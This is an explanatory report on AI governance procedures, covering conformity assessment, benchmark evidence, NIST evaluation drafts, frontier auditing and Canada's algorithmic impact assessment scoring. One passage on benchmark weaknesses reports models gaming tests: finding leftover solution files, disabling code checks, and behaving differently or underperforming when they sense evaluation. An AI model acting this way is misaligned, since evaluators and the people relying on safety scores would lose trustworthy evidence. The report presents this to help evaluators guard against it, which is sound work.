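# Procedural Tools for Evaluating AI Systems: Impact Assessments, Certification, Audits and the Evidence They Need

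## What procedural tools are and who uses them

In AI governance, a procedural tool is a structured process for managing or judging an AI system or the organisation that makes it. For example, New York City requires a bias audit of the software that some employers use to screen job applicants. A company may pay an outside firm to examine how it manages its AI work and certify it if it passes. Governments test new AI models for dangerous abilities, and developers write documents arguing that their models are safe enough to release. In each case, people follow set steps and leave a record that someone else, usually a buyer or a regulator, can act on.

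### The OECD's three categories

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. These principles call for AI systems that respect human rights and are fair, transparent, robust and safe, but give developers little guidance on what to do. To address this, a working group with members from government, business, trade unions and universities sorted the available tools into technical, procedural and educational ones in the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021). Technical tools address a problem in the system itself. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for instance, is a software package with about 70 metrics for finding bias. Educational tools inform or train people, as Finland's free online course on AI does. Procedural tools "provide operational or process-related implementation guidance".

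The types of procedural tool the group listed are guidelines, governance frameworks, tools for managing risk or a product's lifecycle, codes of conduct for particular sectors, collective agreements, certification, process standards and process-related documentation. Guidelines advise people who are building or using a system, whereas certification ends in a verdict on a particular system or company. Only one of the group's eleven examples is a certification programme, run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body. Most of the others are advice or templates, such as the German Trade Union Confederation's guidelines for AI at work and a Danish self-test for companies with six questions on bias and six on transparency. The examples were only illustrations, so the count is weak evidence about the field, but they do show that the OECD's "procedural" category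 includes many tools that don't lead to a verdict.

The categories came out of a survey that the group ran in June 2020. It drew 75 submissions, though the group's later account, the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, gives the number as "over 75". Private companies sent in 51% of the submissions and the public sector 7%. Each expert reviewed a few chosen at random, none from their own organisation, and together they completed 254 reviews, about 3.4 per submission. They repeatedly complained that the submissions were too different to compare. Some were tools that others could reuse, but some only described an AI product, such as one for detecting fraud, and the group set those aside. The three categories are a way of sorting volunteered examples, so they shouldn't be given much theoretical significance.

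The line between technical and procedural tools is blurry. Certification and standards appear under both headings, as "technical certification" and plain "certification", and as "technical standards" and "process standards". Tools for product development appear under both with the same name. Google's Model Card Toolkit, a template for recording the essential facts about a model, is classed as technical, while Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets, which does much the same for training data, is classed as procedural. The makers of each tool chose its category, which probably explains the difference. A technical standard mostly sets a measurable property of the system, while a process standard mostly sets what people in the organisation have to do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, belong at the technical end, though a procedure may well use a benchmark score as evidence.

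The working group did not assess how good or how complete any tool was. The same is true of the public database that grew out of its work, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit an entry. OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity and remove entries that have not been updated for two years, but the page carries a disclaimer that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". The two statements are compatible if staff check the description of a tool but not whether the tool works. In the summer of 2026, the catalogue included entries as different as a Colombian web application that scores an organisation's AI governance, a Greek guide to writing prompts, and a system that looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings.

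Vendors can treat a listing as an endorsement. Holistic AI, a company that sells audits of AI systems, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, including its bias audit for the New York City law, and then called them "approved tools". A listing shows only that a tool exists and that somebody has described it, so a buyer needs other evidence to judge whether the audit is any good.

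### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The most exact vocabulary for procedures that end in a judgement comes from conformity assessment, an older field that covers electrical goods, food plants and much else. *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the field's terms. It was published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for worldwide use. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object assessed can be a product, process, person, organisation, set of data or even a claim. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, whether in a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it may be detailed or general.

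That definition does not guarantee that the requirement is the right one. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can fully meet the standard and still be dangerous.

*Self Declaration and Attestation*, a NIST presentation (Merkel, 2021), matches each stage of an assessment with a question. The requirement answers "How should it perform?" Determination, the gathering of evidence, answers "How do we know it performs?" Someone then reviews the evidence and, if they decide it is enough, issues a statement, which ISO and IEC call an attestation. This stage answers the question of who says that the object has met the requirement. Surveillance, which repeats some or all of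 the checks to keep the statement valid, answers "What about assurances next week?" If these checks go badly, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it.

Evidence comes mainly from testing, inspection and auditing. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, as a laboratory does with a blood sample. Inspection examines the object and may rely on professional judgement, especially where the requirements are general. An audit gathers relevant information, often records, and evaluates it against requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Carnahan and Phelps point out that testing and inspection do not include an attestation. After a laboratory reports its measurements, someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough and sign that decision.

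The name for that decision depends on who makes it. In first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object, or is itself the object, does the work, and its attestation is called a declaration. Under the ISO/IEC definition, work by a consultant whom the provider controls is also first-party. In second-party assessment, a purchaser or someone else with a user's interest in the object does the work. In third-party assessment, the work is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object, and its attestation is called a certification.

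Governments do not fit neatly into these categories. ISO and IEC count regulators who protect consumers among the organisations that represent users, so these regulators' checks are second-party. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* lists government separately and gives it its own role wherever the law sets the requirements.

Merkel writes that a supplier's own declaration is by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products worldwide, and that a public declaration gives outsiders a definite claim to verify or challenge. Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration generally suitable when failure would do little harm, when appropriate penalties exist, or when the authorities can remove a bad product from the market. The last condition is hard to meet for an AI model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can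 recall the copies.

Merkel notes that third parties have no stake in the sale but do have a financial interest in the assessment. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. The ISO/IEC vocabulary accordingly separates the two, defining independence as freedom from another organisation's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome.

Accreditation is a third-party statement that a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, divides the system for assessing AI into five levels. Level 5, at the bottom, is the AI system or organisation under assessment and the requirements it has to meet. Level 4 holds the rules for assessing that particular kind of object, and level 3 the general rules for an activity such as certifying products.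 Level 2 covers the competence of the assessors, and level 1 the accreditation bodies that examine them. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance, although peers from other bodies may also assess them.

"Audit" is the word most likely to mislead, because its meaning varies between sources. For ISO and IEC, an audit can examine a management system, process, product or service. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a check on an AI system's outcomes by either the company itself or an outsider. It uses "assurance" for a wider examination that includes the processes behind those outcomes. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the auditor is always a third party and examines the safety and security practices of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A news story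 that an AI company "passed an audit" could mean any of these.

The ISO/IEC sequence ends with a statement and the checks that keep it valid, and doesn't cover what anyone does in response. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, included that step in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), published under the Biden administration. The report describes accountability as a process in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation then feeds into consequences through regulation, legal liability or market pressure. Without those consequences, even a thorough evaluation that finds a serious fault may not change anything.

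### Five questions to ask of any procedure

Together, these ideas raise five questions about any assessment: what is being assessed, what requirement it has to meet, who assesses it, what evidence they use, and what happens as a result.

The object of an assessment deserves the most care, because it is often not the AI system itself. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that an organisation's management system meets the standard's requirements. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out, for AI that controls physical machinery, that it does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. There can still be good reasons to assess the organisation. Under the EU's former medical device rules, notified bodies (the assessors that member states designate for third-party product checks) expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system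 for assessment. CEN-CENELEC explain that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessor has to examine how the maker develops it and monitors it after sale.

Standards often don't specify who must carry out an assessment. The American National Standards Institute's *Conformity Assessment in ISO Standards* describes ISO's neutrality principle, under which a conformity assessment standard may not require a third party and must be usable by suppliers, customers and independent bodies. A legislature, a customer or the owner of the assessment scheme therefore decides whether to require a third party, and two companies can cite the same standard after very different checks.

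The table puts the five questions to the main instruments.

| Instrument | Object | Requirement | Assessor | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A planned use of AI | A set list of questions | Usually the organisation planning the use | Its own answers and documents | Safeguards before use |
| Prescribed test | One property, such as bias | A formula or method in a rule | Whoever the rule names | Test results or usage data | Publication, or permission to use |
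| Management-system certification | An organisation's policies and controls | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Audit of records and practice | A certificate, open to withdrawal |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | The EU AI Act | The provider or a notified body | Technical documentation and tests | Access to the EU market |
| Government model testing | A highly capable model | Risks of concern to the state | A government institute | Tests on the model | Findings for developer and government |
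| Safety case | A system in a stated use and setting | Acceptable safety | The developer, sometimes with reviewers | A structured argument with support | A decision on release |
| Independent developer audit | A frontier developer's practices | Agreed criteria | An outside auditor | Documents, staff and system access | A report with findings |
| Incident reporting | Harm or near-harm after release | A reporting threshold | The company, then an authority | Records of the event | Correction or investigation |

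### Who issues the tools

Legislatures and regulators decide which procedures are compulsory, as the European Union did in the AI Act and New York City did in its law on hiring software. They can specify the test in the rule itself or leave the details to standards bodies.

ISO and IEC write voluntary standards but do not check whether organisations follow them. On its *Conformity assessment* page, ISO refers readers who want a certificate to an external certification body. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it even though it is voluntary.

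In the United States, NIST publishes guidance on managing AI risk. Since February 2024 it has also housed the federal institute for testing AI models, originally called the US AI Safety Institute. The OECD both catalogues and issues tools. It has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and it supports the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. Developers of advanced AI have been able to use the Hiroshima framework since February 2025 to report voluntarily on how they handle risk. In January 2026, two OECD committees approved the organisation's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

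Private assessors do much of the checking. Some are large certification firms with long experience in other industries, such as Bureau Veritas and DNV, and others are young companies that work only on AI. Some organizations have more than one role. BSI, the British Standards Institution, sells certification and is also a partner in the AI Standards Hub, a British project whose database of published AI standards now feeds the OECD catalogue. For a single AI management certificate, ISO and IEC write the requirements, a certification firm examines the company, and an accreditation body vouches for the certification firm. Customers and regulators then decide whether to give the certificate any weight.

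## How a procedure differs from a benchmark

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answered correctly. A score of 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, means that one model, run with particular settings, answered 90% of those questions correctly. An employer or a hospital needs to know whether a system is acceptable for a particular job, and inferring that from a benchmark score takes several steps.

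Anyone who relies on a benchmark score has to infer that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. They also have to assume that the questions measure the property they care about (construct validity), that the results carry over to ordinary use (external validity), and that the model behaves the same way after a company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Even if all of this holds, someone still has to decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, which no measurement can settle.

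NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes evaluation, testing, verification and validation. NIST still listed the standard as a draft outline at the end of July 2026, and plans to develop it and then submit it to the ISO/IEC standards process. Evaluation means finding out whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing, in the ISO/IEC sense, is one method of evaluation, such as counting how many inputs from a dataset a system answers in the approved way. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against the needs of its intended use. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation's own requirements. The makers of a public benchmark don't know these things about a future buyer, so their score can't validate the buyer's system on its own.

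The table compares a typical benchmark with a typical procedure.

| | Benchmark | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | A model's answers to fixed tasks | A system in use, or the organisation behind it |
| Claim | "The model scored 90% on these items" | "This meets the stated requirement" |
| Threshold | Usually none, since scores mostly serve to compare models | Set by a law, a standard, a customer or the assessor |
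| Judge | A scoring program, or a person or model with a marking guide | A person or body that answers for the decision |
| Context of use | Whatever the test's makers imagined | Usually part of what the assessor examines |
| Consequence | A place in a ranking | Approval, refusal, correction or withdrawal |

A benchmark is one kind of evidence that a procedure can use. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark produced through a partnership with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry. An agency that uses it will still have to decide what score is cause for concern and what to do about a model that reaches that score.

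Procedures can also set conditions that evidence must meet. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model's performance, not a flaw in the set-up), external validity and reproducibility. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites that requirement. The network brings together government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU.

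### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to use an AI system that reads CVs and recommends which applicants to interview, and a rule requires such systems to get at least 85% of cases right. The test consists of 200 old applications, ten for each of 20 jobs, and experienced recruiters have decided the right answer for each one. The system agrees with the recruiters on 180 applications, so it scores 90% and appears to pass.

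A different set of 200 applications would have given a somewhat different score. If the results are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 86% to 94%. The lower end is just above 85%, so the result is still a pass after allowing for this sampling error.

The results probably aren't independent, though. If the system misreads a job description, it is likely to get several of the ten applications for that job wrong. Suppose results for the same job have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation. Here the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 applications carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The standard error rises to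 about 3.5 points and the interval widens to about 83% to 97%, so the test no longer shows that the system is good enough, although it may well be.

The company needs more jobs in the test, not just more applications for the same 20. However many applications it added for those jobs, the test would be equivalent to at most 100 independent items (the 20 jobs divided by the correlation of 0.2), and the lower end of the interval would stay at about 84%. If the score stayed at 90%, 39 jobs with ten applications each would just be enough.

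The rule also has to specify whether the score itself or the lower end of the interval must reach 85%. The system passes on the score whether or not the applications come in groups, but it fails on the lower end once the company allows for the grouping. The choice should depend on whether it does more harm to approve a bad system or to refuse a good one.

The 85% could also refer either to these applications or to applications in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the items that might have been in it. If the rule were only about the 200 old applications, the only uncertainty would come from the system giving different answers on different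 runs, not from the choice of applications. An employer cares about future applicants, so it needs generalised accuracy, which the two intervals above describe. The distinction also affects rankings. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Even a reliable score of 90% would not show how many of the mistakes were suitable people rejected and how many were unsuitable people recommended. If only 20 of the 200 applicants were suitable, a system that rejected everybody would score 90%. The International Network uses hiring to show that the purpose should determine the metric. An employer that fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of suitable applicants that the system finds. An employer that wants a shortlist it can trust should look at precision, the share of recommended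 applicants who are suitable.

The score also depends on who applied in the past. If the test contains only ten people with foreign qualifications, one mistake changes the result for that group by ten percentage points, and the employer can't tell how well the system would treat a hundred of them. The score doesn't measure whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, or has the time and authority to overrule the system. It doesn't measure redress either, meaning whether a rejected applicant can find out what happened and get a person to look again. Two employers could buy the same system, with the same score, and treat their applicants very differently. A procedure meant to protect applicants therefore has to examine the employer as well as the software.

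### What official bodies ask of benchmark evidence

Government bodies have started to describe what a good benchmark evaluation involves, though most of their documents are drafts or voluntary guidance. NIST's main text on the subject is AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Comments on the draft closed at the end of March, and the International Network's guide still cited the January version in July.

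The draft focuses on measuring capabilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on the draft, argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. The CV example supports this argument, because a system that gives the same application different answers on Monday and Tuesday is unfair in a way that its average score does not show.

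The International Network wrote its guide for third parties that run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It asks them to write down their purpose before they start testing, and to define exactly what they are measuring and leaving out. They should read test items themselves where possible, and check whether the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them.

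Much of the advice concerns elicitation, the practice of adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators who make these adjustments using the same items that produce the final score tend to get a score that is too high. The International Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to explore with two to five items, tune on 70 to 80% of the items and keep 20 to 30% for the final result. This makes the final score more trustworthy but less precise, because it rests on fewer items. An employer that followed this advice with its 200 applications would have only 40 to 60 left for the final test. With 50 applications and a score of 90%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 98%, even if the results were independent.

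Evaluators should also keep full records, including the settings they tried and discarded. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the published score is typical or the best of many attempts. The company that hosts a model can also affect the result, because different hosts may run the same model with different limits or with compressed weights. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information if evaluations are poorly designed.

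Interpreting results is outside the scope of the network's guide. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in it and deliver a sound score, but the recipient would still have to work out what the score meant for a particular use.

AI 800-3 covers only the statistical part of analysis. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models. This technique estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. However, it relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

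The technique can also reveal problems that an average hides. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found difficult. NIST gives two possible explanations: people and models may find different things hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from one question to another. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern. Someone deploying a model would need a different remedy in each case, because repeating a question and taking the majority answer may help with inconsistency but does little when a model gets the same question wrong every time.

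### When a good score misleads

Narrow intervals do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In the CV example, the recruiters' decisions are treated as the right answers. If the recruiters undervalued people with gaps in their employment, the system can score well by doing the same. Because the test measures agreement with recruiters, the company would need other evidence to claim that the system picks suitable people. It might look at how well new employees perform, for instance, though that would not show whether the people it rejected were suitable.

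This is the problem of construct validity. The International Network asks evaluators to explain how the tasks relate to real applications, justify their choice of tasks and metrics, compare the benchmark with others on the same subject and discuss its limitations. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily mark. If another AI model does the marking, people should check a representative sample of its marks. These steps let a reviewer see the evaluators' reasoning, but they don't guarantee that it is right.

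Contamination is a separate problem. A model trained on a benchmark's contents, or even on material in the same format, may score higher than it would on unseen questions. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or the answers private. In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July 2026, outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and NIST uses them to test models volunteered by developers, who never see the data. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

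AITE is still very small. It began with results from a single model and three tests, which involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement (2026). NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but has given no dates for the later phases. It has also cautioned against reading too much into the early results, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported. Keeping the questions private gives better protection against contamination, but it makes construct validity harder to check. Outsiders can't inspect the questions to see whether they measure the right thing, so they have to trust NIST and the organisations that supply the data.

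Models can also take shortcuts during a test. The International Network's examples include searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, and disabling the checks that code is supposed to pass. It advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task needs it, isolate the test environment, and scan the transcripts for cheating.

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being evaluated. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions that it might be in a test, and the International Network wants evaluators to report such cases and discuss how they affect the result. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and researchers do not yet have an established way to measure how often this happens.

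Keeping questions private does little to stop a model from recognising a test, since it could recognise the style without having seen the questions. The problem is probably worst for tests of behaviour. Recognising a test won't help a model answer a chemistry question that is beyond it, although it could deliberately do worse. But the model could easily refuse a harmful request that it would have carried out for an ordinary user. An assessor who relies on a clean safety score therefore needs some reason to think the model would behave the same way outside the test.

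One response to these weaknesses is using several kinds of evidence. In August 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 200-2, for assessing many types of AI system, from older statistical models to autonomous agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation sets out its objectives, designs the measurements, carries them out and then questions what the results mean. The name combines "decathlon" with the initials of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The system goes through a series of events, each of which produces data on a concept the organisation wants to measure.

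NIST's draft evaluation framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) sees this flexibility as a strength. Marks points to the draft's use of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer that optimises a system for a benchmark may raise the system's score without improving its performance in real use. Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it did not test.

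These are good questions for the CV company, but a flexible framework lets companies choose their own objectives, so they can choose easy ones, and two companies' results may not be comparable. A regulator that wants to apply the same rule to everyone will probably still need some fixed tests.

NIST is also developing methods that include people in the test. Its ARIA programme combines expert judgement with feedback from human testers and examines how systems perform in varied real-world conditions, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In November 2026, NIST opened comments on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI. An uplift study measures how much better people can do a task with AI than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. For the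 CV screener, an uplift study would measure how well recruiters choose with and without the system, which is closer to what the employer wants to know than the system's score alone.

### When a correct finding misleads about the whole

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a valid test with an accurate result if they apply the result to something larger than the thing tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen at frontier developers.

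The first is portfolio blindness. A developer rarely has only one model. Besides its main public product, it may have early versions for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. An assessor could correctly find that the public product is well controlled without examining a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

Configuration drift can mislead an assessor even about a single product. The model stays the same, but the company changes the model's instructions, filters, tools or search sources. Relaxing one filter can make misuse easier. A result from before the change, or from a test version that never matched the public one, does not describe the system people are using.

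Safe parts also don't always make a safe system, a problem the paper calls non-compositional safety and security. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent, a system that chains many actions and uses other software. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong. A benchmark of the model alone could therefore make the complete system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

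The fourth error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or model weights more exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that auditors should examine the company as a whole, and grades audits partly by how many of these errors they can rule out. That makes sense for a developer with many models and valuable secrets. An employer that buys one CV screener has neither the means nor much reason to audit its supplier's entire business. Configuration drift is a more immediate danger for the employer. Its contract can require the supplier to report every change to the model, its instructions or its filters, so that the employer can repeat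 the test before relying on the old score.

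## Impact assessments before a system is used

In an impact assessment, an organisation studies how a planned use of AI could affect people. The assessment covers much of what a benchmark leaves out, such as whose applications the software will process and whether anyone can overrule it.

Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal department that runs unemployment insurance, made an impact assessment for a model that sorts a backlog of claims. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. The department has had about 300,000 of these tasks a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims where the model predicts no change and assign officers to the rest.

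Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the usual steps in an impact assessment. The team describes the system and the people it affects, in this case claimants. It identifies possible harms, the worst being that the model closes the file of someone who should have received more money. It rates those harms by how serious they are, how long they last and whether they can be reversed. Then it plans safeguards. In this case, staff check a random sample of the claims the model would close, and an officer recalculates the claim if a claimant asks about the file. Someone with authority decides whether to go ahead, the department publishes the result, and the team revises it when the system changes.

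### How Canada scores a system

Canada uses these steps to calculate a score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after April 2020. It applies when a system makes or supports a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a work permit, a benefit or a government job. It therefore also covers systems that only advise an officer.

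Before using such a system, the department fills in an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run. The points from 65 questions about risk, up to 169 in total, make up the system's raw impact score. Another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points, produce the mitigation score.

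If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system receives.

The table lists the main duties at each level, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

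| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | A machine may make it | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | A machine may make it | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A human must make it | Deputy head, the department's top official |
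| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A human must make it | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the data and model for bias, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit also gets an explanation of the main factors behind the refusal.

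### A worked example

Suppose a department wants a model to sort new disability benefit claims. Claims that look sound go straight to payment, and the others go to an officer for review. The team fills in the questionnaire as follows (the scores are invented, but the maximums are real).

| Risk area | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
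| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 90 |

The team also earns 60 of the 77 mitigation points, or 78%, which is just too few for the deduction, so the score stays at 90. A score of 90 out of 169 is 53%, which is Level III. At that level, a human has to make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head has to approve the system.

Suppose the team finds two more mitigation points. On an earlier version of the form, answering "yes" to having a documented process for testing data for bias was worth two points. With 62 points the team gets the deduction, and the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%. The system is now at Level II, so the model may decide claims without an officer, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

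Changing two risk answers would have the same effect. The earlier form gave three points if the clients were particularly vulnerable and four if the system's work required judgement or discretion. If the same values applied here and the team changed both answers from "yes" to "no", the raw score would drop to 83, or 49%, which is Level II even with no extra safeguards.

Most systems are not this close to a boundary, but the deduction can move any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II. A system needs a raw score of about 151 out of 169 to reach Level IV after the deduction.

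The impact questions, which cover people's rights, health, income and so on, are worth 52 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31% and land in Level II, so severe harm to the people concerned isn't enough by itself to require a human decision. No real system would score this way, since a harmful system usually handles personal data too. In the unemployment insurance assessment, 18 of the 30 risk points came from questions about data, such as whether the model used several sources or connected to other IT systems.

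### Who checks the answers

The team that wants the system also chooses the answers, and a low score means less work for that team. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the Canadian form for relying on yes/no questions that seem subjective, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, with no room to elaborate. It also faults completed assessments for explaining little about why a system might go wrong.

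The rule for missing information adds to the problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a team gets no credit for something it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it means a team records the lowest risk when it doesn't know what the risk is.

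Two published assessments on the same version of the form show how differently departments can judge vulnerability. Employment and Social Development Canada answered that people claiming unemployment insurance were not particularly vulnerable. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* of an AI assistant for staff who sort out errors in public servants' pay, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered that its clients were particularly vulnerable. The second answer is defensible because public servants have had years of trouble with their payroll system, but it is harder to see why the same answer shouldn't apply to people who have lost their jobs.

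The written explanations are uneven too. The unemployment insurance team answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. One of the questions was why any effects on claimants would be brief and reversible, which the paragraph doesn't address. The team also reported that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". That could mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are. On the second reading, one closed file in ten would be wrong, so the difference matters to claimants. The assessment result was Level I, which requires no peer review or notice.

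In the pay assessment, the department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, mainly citing possible cost savings. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the assistant would make work less stressful for the department's staff, so a benefit to staff raised the risk score. The 15% deduction reduced the raw score of 54 to 46, which is Level II.

Even the levels are hard to compare. Two of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe the unemployment insurance triage in the same words, but the one with a raw score of 27 is at Level II, while the one with 30 points is at Level I. The forms have different layouts, so a change in the questionnaire probably explains this. The previous version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation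 questions, and a published score means little without the maximum that applied at the time.

Defenders of self-scoring can reply that departments must publish their answers and that experts review the riskier systems. Publication seems to help, and outsiders can see the weaknesses above only because of it. Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* that assessments from Canada's immigration department were the main public source of information on the systems that affect immigration lawyers' clients. The lawyer William Tao, who had criticised the process, was surprised when the department also published its analysis of how a work-permit tool treated people of different genders and ages. Lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

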